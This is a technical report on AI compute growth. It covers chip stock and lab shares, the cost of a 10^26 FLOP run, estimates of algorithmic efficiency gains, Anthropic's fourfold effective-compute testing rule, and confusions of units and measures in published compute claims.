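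If additions grow at a steady rate, the growth rate of the stock gradually approaches that rate. In 2025 the stock tripled to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so manufacturers added roughly 13 million that year, 2.7 times as many as in 2024. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will reach 33 million in 2026 and bring the stock to 53 million. The stock would then have grown 2.7-fold in 2026, and it would grow 2.6-fold in 2027. If additions stopped growing after 2026, the stock would still grow 1.6-fold in 2027, so reports of flat chip sales and of fast-growing compute could both be right.

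The growth rate for leading supercomputers happens to match the current rate for additions, but Pilz and colleagues fitted it to systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they opened. The number of chips in these machines and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6× a year, which multiplies to about 2.5×. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 H100-equivalents. That series covers little more than two years and a handful of sites.

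### How much of the world's compute the leading labs use

The companies that own most AI chips are not always the ones that use them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies, so chip sales records don't show how much either of them has.

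OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to convert these figures into chip counts. Epoch AI divides each year's added power among Nvidia's chip models in proportion to Nvidia's sales at the time. Including the power for its share of the server and other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, while a Blackwell chip in the common GB200 system needs about 2,090 watts and is 2.5 times as fast. This method gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimated 1.64 million from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion.

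Epoch AI arrives at a share of 10% to 15% by dividing 1.74 million by the world total, which gives 11% if 16 million H100-equivalents were running and 14.5% if 12 million were. The range mostly reflects uncertainty about how long chips take to install. With the error in OpenAI's own figure included, the share could be from about 8% to 18%.

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 (90% interval) | Main evidence for 2025 |
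|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 million | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | its own figures for power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 million | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Google's chips and a rough guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 0.21 million | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | an OpenAI memo to investors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 million | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Meta's chips and a rough guess at the lab's share |
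| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.20 million | 0.64 million (0.59–0.79) | company statements about its Memphis data centres |

The five labs had about 6.1 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents, or 38%. Much of the rest ran smaller developers' models, the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, and other kinds of AI. The evidence is uneven. The estimate for Anthropic starts from a rival's account of Anthropic's power capacity, and Epoch AI calls its own split of Meta's chips "vibe-sy".

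Their combined compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Labs can outgrow the industry for a while by taking chips that others would have used. Epoch AI gives the example of two labs that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. After five years, they would use about 80% of the total. From then on, they could grow only as fast as chip production.

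### Why installed compute does not convert into training runs

At 40% utilisation, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could perform about 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, enough for more than 40 training runs the size of Grok 4's. The 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide could do about 400 such runs a year. Developers train far fewer frontier models than that, because most of the capacity goes to other work.

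About half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, or $8 billion, went to research and development, according to Epoch AI. Most of the rest went to serving users. Final training runs are a minor part of even the research spending. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to neither inference nor training runs. OpenAI's cloud bill that year was reportedly $6.8 billion, so more than $3.4 billion must have gone elsewhere, presumably to experiments and other development work. Research and training compute together cost about $5 billion, which leaves less than $1.6 billion, or under a third, for training runs.

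This calculation combines press reports about one company in one year, and other labs may divide their chips differently. Grok 4's training run used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about a fifth of what xAI's entire fleet at the end of 2024 could have done in a year, and about a tenth of what OpenAI's larger fleet at that date could have done.

A lab that gets more chips doesn't necessarily train a larger model. OpenAI's installed compute grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, but GPT-5, which it released that year, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The extra chips could serve more users and run more experiments. Installed compute limits how large a training run can be, but the largest runs in recent years have stayed well below that limit.

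### Purchase prices and lower-precision arithmetic

Epoch AI finds that the performance bought per dollar spent on AI chips has risen by an average of 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. Almost none of that gain came before mid-2024. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips came to make up most of the spending, so the average is a poor guide to any single year.

Data on supercomputers show slower improvement in performance per dollar over a longer period. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading systems grew 1.9× a year while their performance grew 2.5×, which implies that performance per dollar improved by about 1.3× a year from 2019 to early 2025.

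That slower rate leaves out the gain from switching to shorter numbers, because Pilz and colleagues measured these speeds with 16-bit numbers throughout. A developer who switches gets that gain in addition to the cheaper hardware.

Two of Nvidia's chips show how large this extra gain can be. An A100 cost roughly $12,000 in 2022 and 2023 and performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 26 billion per dollar. A B200, a Blackwell chip that cost about $37,000 in late 2025, performs 68 billion per dollar with 16-bit numbers and 135 billion with 8-bit numbers. A developer who went from 16-bit training on A100s to 8-bit training on B200s would get about 5.2 times as many operations per dollar. Cheaper hardware contributes a factor of 2.6. Shorter numbers contribute a factor of 2, which is about two-fifths of the gain on a logarithmic scale. These are peak speeds, so the real gain depends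 on utilisation and on whether the model trains equally well with less precise numbers. Shorter numbers also can't keep adding gains at this rate, because few further halvings are possible after going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4.

### Rental prices and the 2026 shortage

Chip rents change much more than purchase prices. Epoch AI estimates that the average price of a Hopper chip fell by about a sixth, from about $31,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. In August 2025, a survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis found three-year rentals at $1.30 an hour. Longer contracts cost less per hour, which explains part of the drop. But rents for old chips also fall when newer chips do the same work for less, and they change quickly with supply and demand.

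In 2026 the trend reversed. By May, rental prices had risen by about 30%, and Epoch AI considers the rapid expansion of Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. A later deal suggests that some customers pay far more. SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month. Assuming that these are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI does, Google pays about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. A dollar at that price buys less than a third of the computation it bought at the August 2025 rate of $1.30, even though the hardware itself had become more cost-effective. (A single large deal in a tight market may include a premium, so $4.50 is not an average.)

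Higher rental prices also make spending a poor measure of computing growth. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. If the hourly price of compute rises, the number of hours they buy grows more slowly than their spending.

It is unclear how much the memory shortage of 2026 added to the price of AI chips. Epoch AI puts the usual cost of the fast memory in these chips at $10 to $20 per gigabyte. At the midpoint, the 141 gigabytes in an H200 cost about $2,100, which is a small part of the chip's price but a larger part of what it costs Nvidia to make. If the price of memory doubled and Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, a $26,000 chip would become about 8% more expensive. If Nvidia kept its gross margin of about 75%, the increase would be closer to a third. A shortage could also raise chip rental prices without changing list prices, by delaying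 new supply.

### The cost of a 10^26 FLOP run

An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The time needed for California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is then:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that comes to about $140 million. At the price in the Google–SpaceX deal, it comes to more than $300 million.

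| Price per H100-equivalent hour | Basis | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| under $1 | Epoch AI's estimate of what Google pays to use its own TPUs | under $70 million |
| $1.30 | three-year H100 rental, August 2025 | $90 million |
| $2.00 | round figure | $139 million |
| $4.50 | Google–SpaceX deal, from October 2026 | $313 million |

The $4.50 figure is the most recent, but most developers probably pay less. Adding the 30% increase to the August 2025 rate gives about $1.70 an hour, or $117 million for the run. A reasonable range for late 2026 is therefore about $120 million to $310 million. Companies on older contracts would pay near the bottom of that range, and those that need a large cluster at short notice would pay near the top. A legal trigger fixed at $100 million would not have covered this run at the 2025 price but would have covered it a year later.

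For a company that buys its chips, the cost of the run depends on the accounting. Finishing the run in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s, or some $740 million of chips at 2025 prices, but the company would still own them afterwards. If the purchase price is spread over five years of use, each chip costs about 58 cents an hour, and the run's share is $40 million, not counting servers, networking, buildings and electricity.

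Training with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation would halve all of these figures. But they cover only the final run. If other developers divide their research compute as OpenAI seems to have done in 2024, a developer that spends $140 million on a final run spends at least another $300 million on experiments and other development work.

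## What experiments and benchmark statistics show about algorithmic gains

A training run of 10^26 FLOP produces a better model in late 2026 than a run of the same size would have in 2020, because developers have learned to use computation more effectively. Effective compute measures this gain by estimating how much compute an earlier year's methods would need to match today's model.

### The base year, the performance measure and the slope

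To estimate the size of that imaginary run, a researcher has to fix a base year, choose a measure of performance, and assume a curve for how performance on that measure rises with compute under the old methods. Call the curve P₀. The effective compute of a new model is the value C_eff that satisfies

P₀(C_eff) = performance of the new model

and the algorithmic gain is C_eff divided by the FLOP that the new model's training really took. Over a limited range, many benchmark scores rise roughly in a straight line as compute grows tenfold, a hundredfold and so on. If the old methods gain k points for each tenfold increase, and the new model scores Δ points more than an old one with the same training compute, the gain is 10^(Δ/k).

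In an example with invented scores, two models from different years are each trained with 10^24 FLOP. On a general-knowledge test, the old methods gain 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the newer model scores 5 points higher than the older one. The old methods would need 10^(5/10), or about 3.2, times as much compute to match it, which is the algorithmic gain. On a coding test, the old methods gain 20 points per tenfold increase and the newer model scores 20 points higher, so the algorithmic gain is 10. The newer model's effective compute is therefore about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP on the general-knowledge test and 10^25 FLOP on the coding test, and both figures are correct.

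The slope matters just as much. If the old methods improved by 15 points on the coding test for each tenfold increase in compute, instead of 20, the algorithmic gain would be about 22-fold instead of 10-fold. Old models of the right size rarely exist, so researchers usually have to guess the slope from a handful of smaller ones.

### Fixed accuracy and fixed loss

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute it took to train later image classifiers to the accuracy that AlexNet had reached in 2012 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute required had therefore halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7× a year. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass.

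Even this fairly clean measurement depends on when training stopped. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and the gain would have been 30× instead of 44× if its developers had stopped there. The choice of task matters more. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in three years, which means the compute needed halved every six months. A 2022 statistical study applied a different method to ImageNet and estimated a halving time of 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. It is one of four estimates that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools. The 16-month figure thus describes one way of measuring progress on one task up to 2019, which limits how well it supports claims about language models.

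For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known results on standard collections of text. Their measure was the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. (Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale.) They started from a published scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants. They then let each parameter and each token count for more every year:

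N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of the model and Y₀ is the base year. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, the growth rates α′ and β′ add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The fit gave a halving every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), equivalent to an annual gain of 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the range as 2× to 6×.

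The formula assumes smooth exponential progress at the same rate for every developer and at every scale. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of it, and pooling the ten best gave nearly the same halving time but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. In 2026 Anson Ho, the paper's first author, updated the data in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and the interval for annual progress runs from 1.5× to 64×. The researcher Parker Whitfill objected that some labs have much better methods than others at any given date, and Ho accepts that this objection is potentially devastating. Ignoring these differences could bias the estimate in either direction, and the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

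The estimated rate, extended from 2014 to 2023, implies that 2014 methods would have needed about 22,000 times as much compute to match 2023 methods. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that they observed no gain of that size in their data. They also warned that some innovations may help only large models or only small ones.

### Stitching benchmarks together

A model that predicts encyclopedia text well may still be poor at mathematics or programming, and the tests that measure those skills are useful only briefly. Early models score near zero on them, and within a year or two the leading models score near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, addresses this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assigns each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. A model's expected score is 50% when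 the two numbers are equal, and it follows an S-shaped curve as the difference between them changes.

The next step relates a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b represents the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year and the average slope was 0.168, so the yearly factor is e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

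To measure k, the researchers needed families of models that a developer had trained at several sizes, using the same methods and training data. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, with four models each.

| Family used for the slope | k | Reduction in compute per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

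The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out. Without it, the estimate would be 4× or 5×. They also had to assume that progress is equally fast at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this.

The rate of algorithmic progress may also vary over time. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. This is a reason to doubt that a rate from 2012 to 2023 still holds in 2026, although more training compute also raises the index, so it doesn't measure algorithmic progress alone.

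### Catching up at 60× a year

The highest well-known estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher's analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It uses models from 2023 to 2025 and a composite score from Artificial Analysis. For each score level, Scher picked out every model that reached the level with less training compute than any before it, and fitted a line through them. A weighted average of the slopes implied that the training compute needed to reach a given score fell 57× a year, which Scher rounded to 60×. The median slope gave 16×.

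Some of the individual slopes are implausibly steep. The implied reduction in compute was 2× a year at one level and almost 30,000× a year at another. The steepest line began with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less estimated compute. That gap did not come from a vastly better training method invented during the week. Ho gives an even more extreme example, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well on roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a 5^12, or 244 million-fold, reduction.

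One critic argued that the headline number was high mainly because of a few large, inefficient models, chiefly Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. If a developer makes up for weak methods by using much more compute, the next developer to reach the same level will seem to have made a large efficiency gain. Scher repeated the calculation without those two models, and the weighted average fell to 44× while the median stayed at 16×. The critic then withdrew the claim that they were the main cause, but still considered the method unreliable. The median is the better summary here because a single unusual pair of models has little effect on it.

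By the end, the two sides were closer than the headline suggests. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match a DeepSeek model from September 2025 would fall 20-fold within a year, and the critic predicted about 13-fold.

A more basic reason not to multiply a frontier developer's training compute by 16 or 60 each year is that developers who are catching up have advantages a pioneer lacks. They know the goal is reachable, and they can train on the outputs of the model they are chasing, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT language model with 3% of the training compute. But the 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT, and distillation by itself does not produce a model better than the best one already available. Recent models also use more inference compute on each question, which raises their scores without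 adding to their training compute.

An estimate based on prices is much lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running a model at a given benchmark score fell 5× to 10× a year. After limiting the data to open models, to reduce the effect of competition on profit margins, and dividing by the fall in hardware prices, it attributed about 3× a year to better algorithms. This figure measures inference efficiency, which may not improve at the same rate as training efficiency.

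*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this 3× a year alongside the 8-month halving time from Ho and colleagues and a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The three halving times are 7½, 8 and 6 months. Their similarity is not strong evidence of agreement, because the 3× describes the price of answers, Ho and colleagues' figure describes pretraining loss, and Amodei's is an informal guess.

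### Removing one innovation at a time

All these estimates of algorithmic progress come from the results of finished models. Researchers can instead run an ablation, in which they replace one component of a modern training method with its older equivalent and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, did this with a small model of 3.6 million parameters in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

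Most gains were modest. A newer way of encoding word order improved efficiency by 44%, and a newer activation function (the simple formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) improved it by 17%. Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps made less than a 5% difference. The largest gains, about 1.9× each, came from moving a normalisation step earlier in each layer and from using a better rule for updating the parameters.

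These gains did not multiply. The separate tests implied that four of the changes would together improve efficiency 3.4-fold, but when the researchers reversed all four at once, the difference was only 1.3-fold. They compare this to testing a Ford Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably do worse than it did in the Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. A forecaster who multiplies the savings reported in separate papers will likewise overstate the total gain.

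At this small scale, a modern model needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the type of neural network that dominated language modelling before the transformer. Published estimates for three improvements that the researchers did not test are roughly 2× for models that use only some of their parameters at a time, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying all four factors gives a gain of 76×. Ho and colleagues' extrapolation was 22,000×, which is 290 times as large.

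### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing factor by training LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. Both improve with more compute, but transformers improve faster. Suppose the loss falls in proportion to C^(−a) under the old method and C^(−b) under the new one, ignoring the part of the loss that no model can remove. Setting the two losses equal gives the gain f at each level of the old method's compute C:

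f(C) = constant × C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale, so a single multiplier describes it. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute. For example, if a is two-thirds of b, every thousandfold increase in compute makes the gain ten times larger, even without any new inventions.

The same pair of methods can therefore have very different multipliers at different scales. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9× at one level of loss and 29× at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about the size the researchers use for 2023, gives a gain of 352× from the switch from LSTMs to early transformers alone. Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's contribution at only 6.6× for runs of 10^22 FLOP, using a formula that barely allows the gain to vary with scale.

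The Chinchilla rule, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between more parameters and more data, was another innovation whose value depends on scale. It contributes a factor of 3.7, and the innovations with a constant effect contribute a factor of 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The two innovations that depend on scale account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. (The paper's abstract gives a higher total of 6,930×.) The 3,360× total is still 6.5 times less than 22,000×. Better data or many small innovations might account for the difference, or the extrapolation might be off.

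Small developers gained much less. At 10^16 FLOP, algorithmic progress over the decade may have been about 20×, less than the 32× hardware improvement implied by Moore's law.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a measurement shows any progress. In a hypothetical case, a developer trains larger transformers every year without changing methods. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage widens with scale, but their gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that an observer can mistake the widening advantage of one old invention for a steady stream of new ones.

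The two factors in effective compute, physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, are therefore not independent. A forecaster who multiplies 5× a year for physical compute by 3× a year for algorithms assumes that the 3× would continue if physical compute stopped growing. But if most of the 3× comes from running existing methods at larger scale, most of the measured algorithmic progress would stop too.

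*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case in which capability equals algorithm quality (A) times training compute (T), but only as long as A is smaller than T. With T fixed at 100, capability rises until A reaches 100, then stays at 10,000 however much the algorithms improve. A counterargument in the paper is that researchers may have invented methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to grow. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

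The exact numbers warrant caution. The experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs, so conclusions about runs near 10^23 FLOP require extrapolating over five orders of magnitude or more. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents can produce large errors in the estimates. Few researchers tried to scale up LSTMs, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out post-training.

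### Estimates from 2026

Ho's current best guess is a gain of 10× a year, counting post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Ho calls the evidence behind it "pretty shoddy" and says the guess might change from day to day. A comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025, supports fast progress. The two models took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates a gain of 2× to 5× a year from this, well below the best guess of 10×.

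A gain of 10× a year is hard to explain by algorithms alone. Developers released GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years apart, so that rate would imply a millionfold gain between them, yet their designs are broadly similar. Ho thinks better training data explains much of the difference. Developers now filter web text heavily, generate synthetic text for the skills they want, and pay specialist firms more than a billion dollars a year for data. Ho and colleagues' 2024 method could not separate better data from better use of the same data, so if Ho is right, some of the gain credited to "algorithmic efficiency" comes from better data.

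When Gundlach held data and model size constant, the rate of algorithmic progress was much lower. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up post by Gundlach, puts it at around 1.6× a year. This estimate deliberately excludes some of the biggest sources of progress, so it and a much higher figure for all progress combined can both be correct.

Post-training is the largest gap in the evidence, because developers publish little about how much compute it takes. The first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold saving in compute, but this came from a single change of method, so it doesn't give an annual rate.

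*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates progress that all developers share from the advantages of particular companies. Over the period studied, shared progress improved efficiency 7.5-fold, while compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the shared gain is about a fifth of the combined increase in efficiency and compute. Developers differed by much more than the shared gain, up to 61-fold, in the compute they needed for the same capability. A model's release date is therefore a rather poor guide to how efficiently its developer trained it, which supports Whitfill's objection.

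The next table converts the main estimates to annual factors. The intervals are 95% intervals except where the table says otherwise.

| What stays fixed | Evidence | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | retrained image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none given |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | statistical fit, published 2022 | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Loss on standard texts | statistical fit to 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3×; with later data, 1.5–64× |
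| Loss, at the scale of leading runs | extrapolated experiments, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | none given |
| Data and model size | follow-up by Gundlach | 1.6× | none given |
| Score on a science benchmark | prices of open models, adjusted for hardware | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× (90%) |
| Capability on combined benchmarks | frontier models and three Llama families | 6× | 1–50× |
| Score on a composite index | cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted average) | Scher's overall guess: 2–200× (80%) |
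| Overall capability, with post-training | Ho's judgement, 2026 | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

Estimates for a single test or a fixed loss mostly lie between 1.7× and 3.2×. Estimates that combine many benchmarks and capture more of the gains from data, post-training and distillation are several times higher. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a 2025 survey by Eli, shows the same split, with 2.5× to 3.5× a year on individual measures but an overall estimate of 6.3×.

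With physical compute growing 5× a year, Ho's guess of 10× a year for algorithms would raise effective compute 125,000-fold in three years, compared with 3,400-fold at 3×. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 1.5× for hardware, 2.5× for investment and 3× for algorithms, and rounds the result down to 10× a year as a conservative estimate. The estimate is conservative compared with Ho's guess, but it assumes that algorithms would keep improving 3× a year whatever happened to hardware and investment. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) quotes a range of 3× to 60× when discussing how quickly a fixed training threshold could lose its effect.

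### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic used effective compute in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must test its models for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards. Earlier versions called for a new full round of testing when effective compute had risen fourfold since the last one. A rule based on physical FLOP would not have triggered testing for models that improved through better methods.

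How often such a rule requires new tests depends on the disputed multiplier. If a developer's physical compute grows 5× a year, its effective compute quadruples in about seven months with algorithmic gains of 2.1× a year, and in just over four months with gains of 10×. Anthropic's policy used 3× a year for gains from post-training, which the company called an informal estimate. Ho notes that the company gave no reasoning for it.

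The rule drew attention in June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company said it was more capable than Claude 3 Opus, its previous best model, but had not reached the fourfold trigger. Anthropic had not explained the calculation in detail, and outside readers disagreed about what it measured. Some thought two models with the same predicted performance had the same effective compute by definition. Others assumed Anthropic multiplied a model's physical compute by the measured efficiency of its architecture.

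The two readings diverge when a developer trains a small model on far more text than is optimal for its size. This makes the model cheaper to run, but the extra training compute improves performance less than it would have in a larger model. Suppose the last model a company tested used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and its new one uses 4 × 10^25 with an architecture that is twice as efficient. Multiplying compute by efficiency gives 8 × 10^25, a fourfold rise, so the company has to test again. But if the balance of size and data wastes half of the compute, the new model performs only as well as one trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on the old architecture and with the usual balance. By the performance definition, effective compute has only doubled and no test is due.

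The scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* allow a rough check of Anthropic's statement under the performance definition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 for capability and Claude 3 Opus scores 1.67. With the average slope of 0.168, the difference corresponds to a factor of e^(0.14/0.168), or about 2.3. The lowest of the three slopes gives the largest factor, which is still only 3.2. Anthropic's claim is plausible on this reading, but the company did not use this scale, and the uncertainty in both scores is large compared with the gap between them.

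Anthropic appears to have dropped the fourfold rule. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy around risk reports that it publishes every three to six months, so this schedule now serves much of the purpose of the effective-compute trigger.

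## How published claims mix the measures

Anthropic's rule specified which quantity it was about, effective compute, though readers disagreed about how the company calculated it. Many public statements about AI compute don't say which quantity they mean, so a number measured for one thing ends up supporting a conclusion about another. Some of these mix-ups only leave out a word, but others change the answer by a factor of a thousand or more.

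### Totals and speeds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note Harned wrote for the law firm Fenwick while California's SB 1047 was still a bill, gives the cluster threshold as "10^20 FLOPs", without "per second". The next sentence of the note uses the same unit for the 10^26 training threshold.

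A single H100 at its 16-bit peak performs 10^20 FLOP in about 28 hours, but reaching 10^20 FLOP per second takes 100,000 of those chips. Harned also mentions a 10^20 data centre performing a 10^26 training run, which would be a million times as much if both figures were totals. The remark makes sense if the data centre's figure is in FLOP per second, because the run would then take a million seconds, or about 12 days. Harned does call the figure a "computing capacity", which points to the correct reading as a speed. The correction doesn't change the note's conclusion, because the legal argument doesn't depend on the unit.

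The chip maker AMD's *From CES 2026 to Yottaflops* (2026) put the world's AI capacity at about one zettaflop in 2022 and nearly 100 zettaflops in January 2026, and forecast more than 10 yottaflops within five years. It correctly defined a yottaflop as a rate, 10^24 operations per second, and showed the growth of training compute in a separate chart. TechRadar's *AMD CEO welcomes us to the "YottaScale era"* then described the forecast as an amount of compute, left out "per second", and wrote 10 yottaflops as a one followed by 24 zeros instead of 25.

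AMD's forecast of ten yottaflops is 10^25 FLOP/s, and the EU's threshold for a single model happens to be 10^25 FLOP. AMD expects the world's chips to be able to do that much computation every second, but a reader who missed the unit could think it expected the whole world to need only as much computation as one model at the threshold. The forecast is fairly ordinary, because a hundredfold increase in five years is 2.5× a year, the rate at which chip sales are growing now. AMD's starting level of 100 zettaflops is less certain, because AMD gave no number format and the figure is about 2.5 times what Epoch AI's count of chips sold by the end of 2025 implies at 8 bits.

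### One model's training and the world's chips

*AI and energy* (Kemene, Valkhof and Greene-Dewasmes, 2024), written for the World Economic Forum, states without citing a source that the computational power needed to sustain AI's growth was doubling roughly every 100 days. The passage is about the electricity that data centres use, so most readers would take the figure to describe all AI computing.

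The Forum's figure, a doubling every 100 days, means growth of about 12.5× a year, and no series for the world's chips shows growth close to that. The closest match is the doubling time of 3.4 months, or about 103 days, that OpenAI published in 2018 for the largest training runs since 2012. If the Forum took its figure from there, it applied a growth rate for the largest training runs up to 2018 to the world's data centres in 2024.

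A survey article, *Intelligent Computing* (2022), may have helped keep the 3.4-month doubling time in circulation by extending it to GPT-3, in 2020. But the article also put the largest model of 2020 at six million times the compute of the breakthrough model of 2012. That is 22.5 doublings in about eight years, or one every 4.3 months.

The Forum's 100-day doubling time gives 2,000-fold growth in three years, while a stock of chips that keeps tripling every year, as it did in 2025, grows 27-fold. A planner who used the Forum's rate to forecast the computing load on the power grid three years ahead would overestimate it by a factor of more than 70.

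In November 2024, the newspaper The National repeated the 100-day doubling time in *Chart of the week* (Jassem, 2024) and added that the energy AI requires was growing by 26% to 36% a year. Those two rates can hardly describe the same machines. Doubling every 100 days means 12.5 times as much computing after a year, and to do that on 1.3 times the energy, hardware would have to become almost ten times as efficient every year. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance per watt of leading AI supercomputers improved 1.34× a year. The World Economic Forum has since updated its article and kept the 100-day figure, which its undated video *How much energy is needed to power your ChatGPT conversation?* attributes to unnamed experts.

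Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) keeps the measures separate, even in its headline. It gives other doubling times for the datasets of language models (eight months) and the electrical power that training requires (about a year). It names its source, Stanford's 2025 AI Index, but the article appeared in September 2026, and figures from the 2025 edition can't show whether growth has slowed since that edition.

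### Additions, stock and electrical power

In 2024 Elon Musk told a conference that the AI compute "coming online" appeared to be increasing tenfold every six months, according to New Atlas' *Elon Musk*. Compute coming online is an addition to the stock. That rate is hundredfold a year, while quarterly chip sales grew only about sixfold even in the boom year of 2023.

The news site Bizcommunity printed what seems to be the same remark, but in its version "the computational power driving AI" doubles every six months instead of growing tenfold. This version also omits the words "coming online", so it sounds like a claim about all the chips in operation. Its growth rate is much closer to the measured one than the original's.

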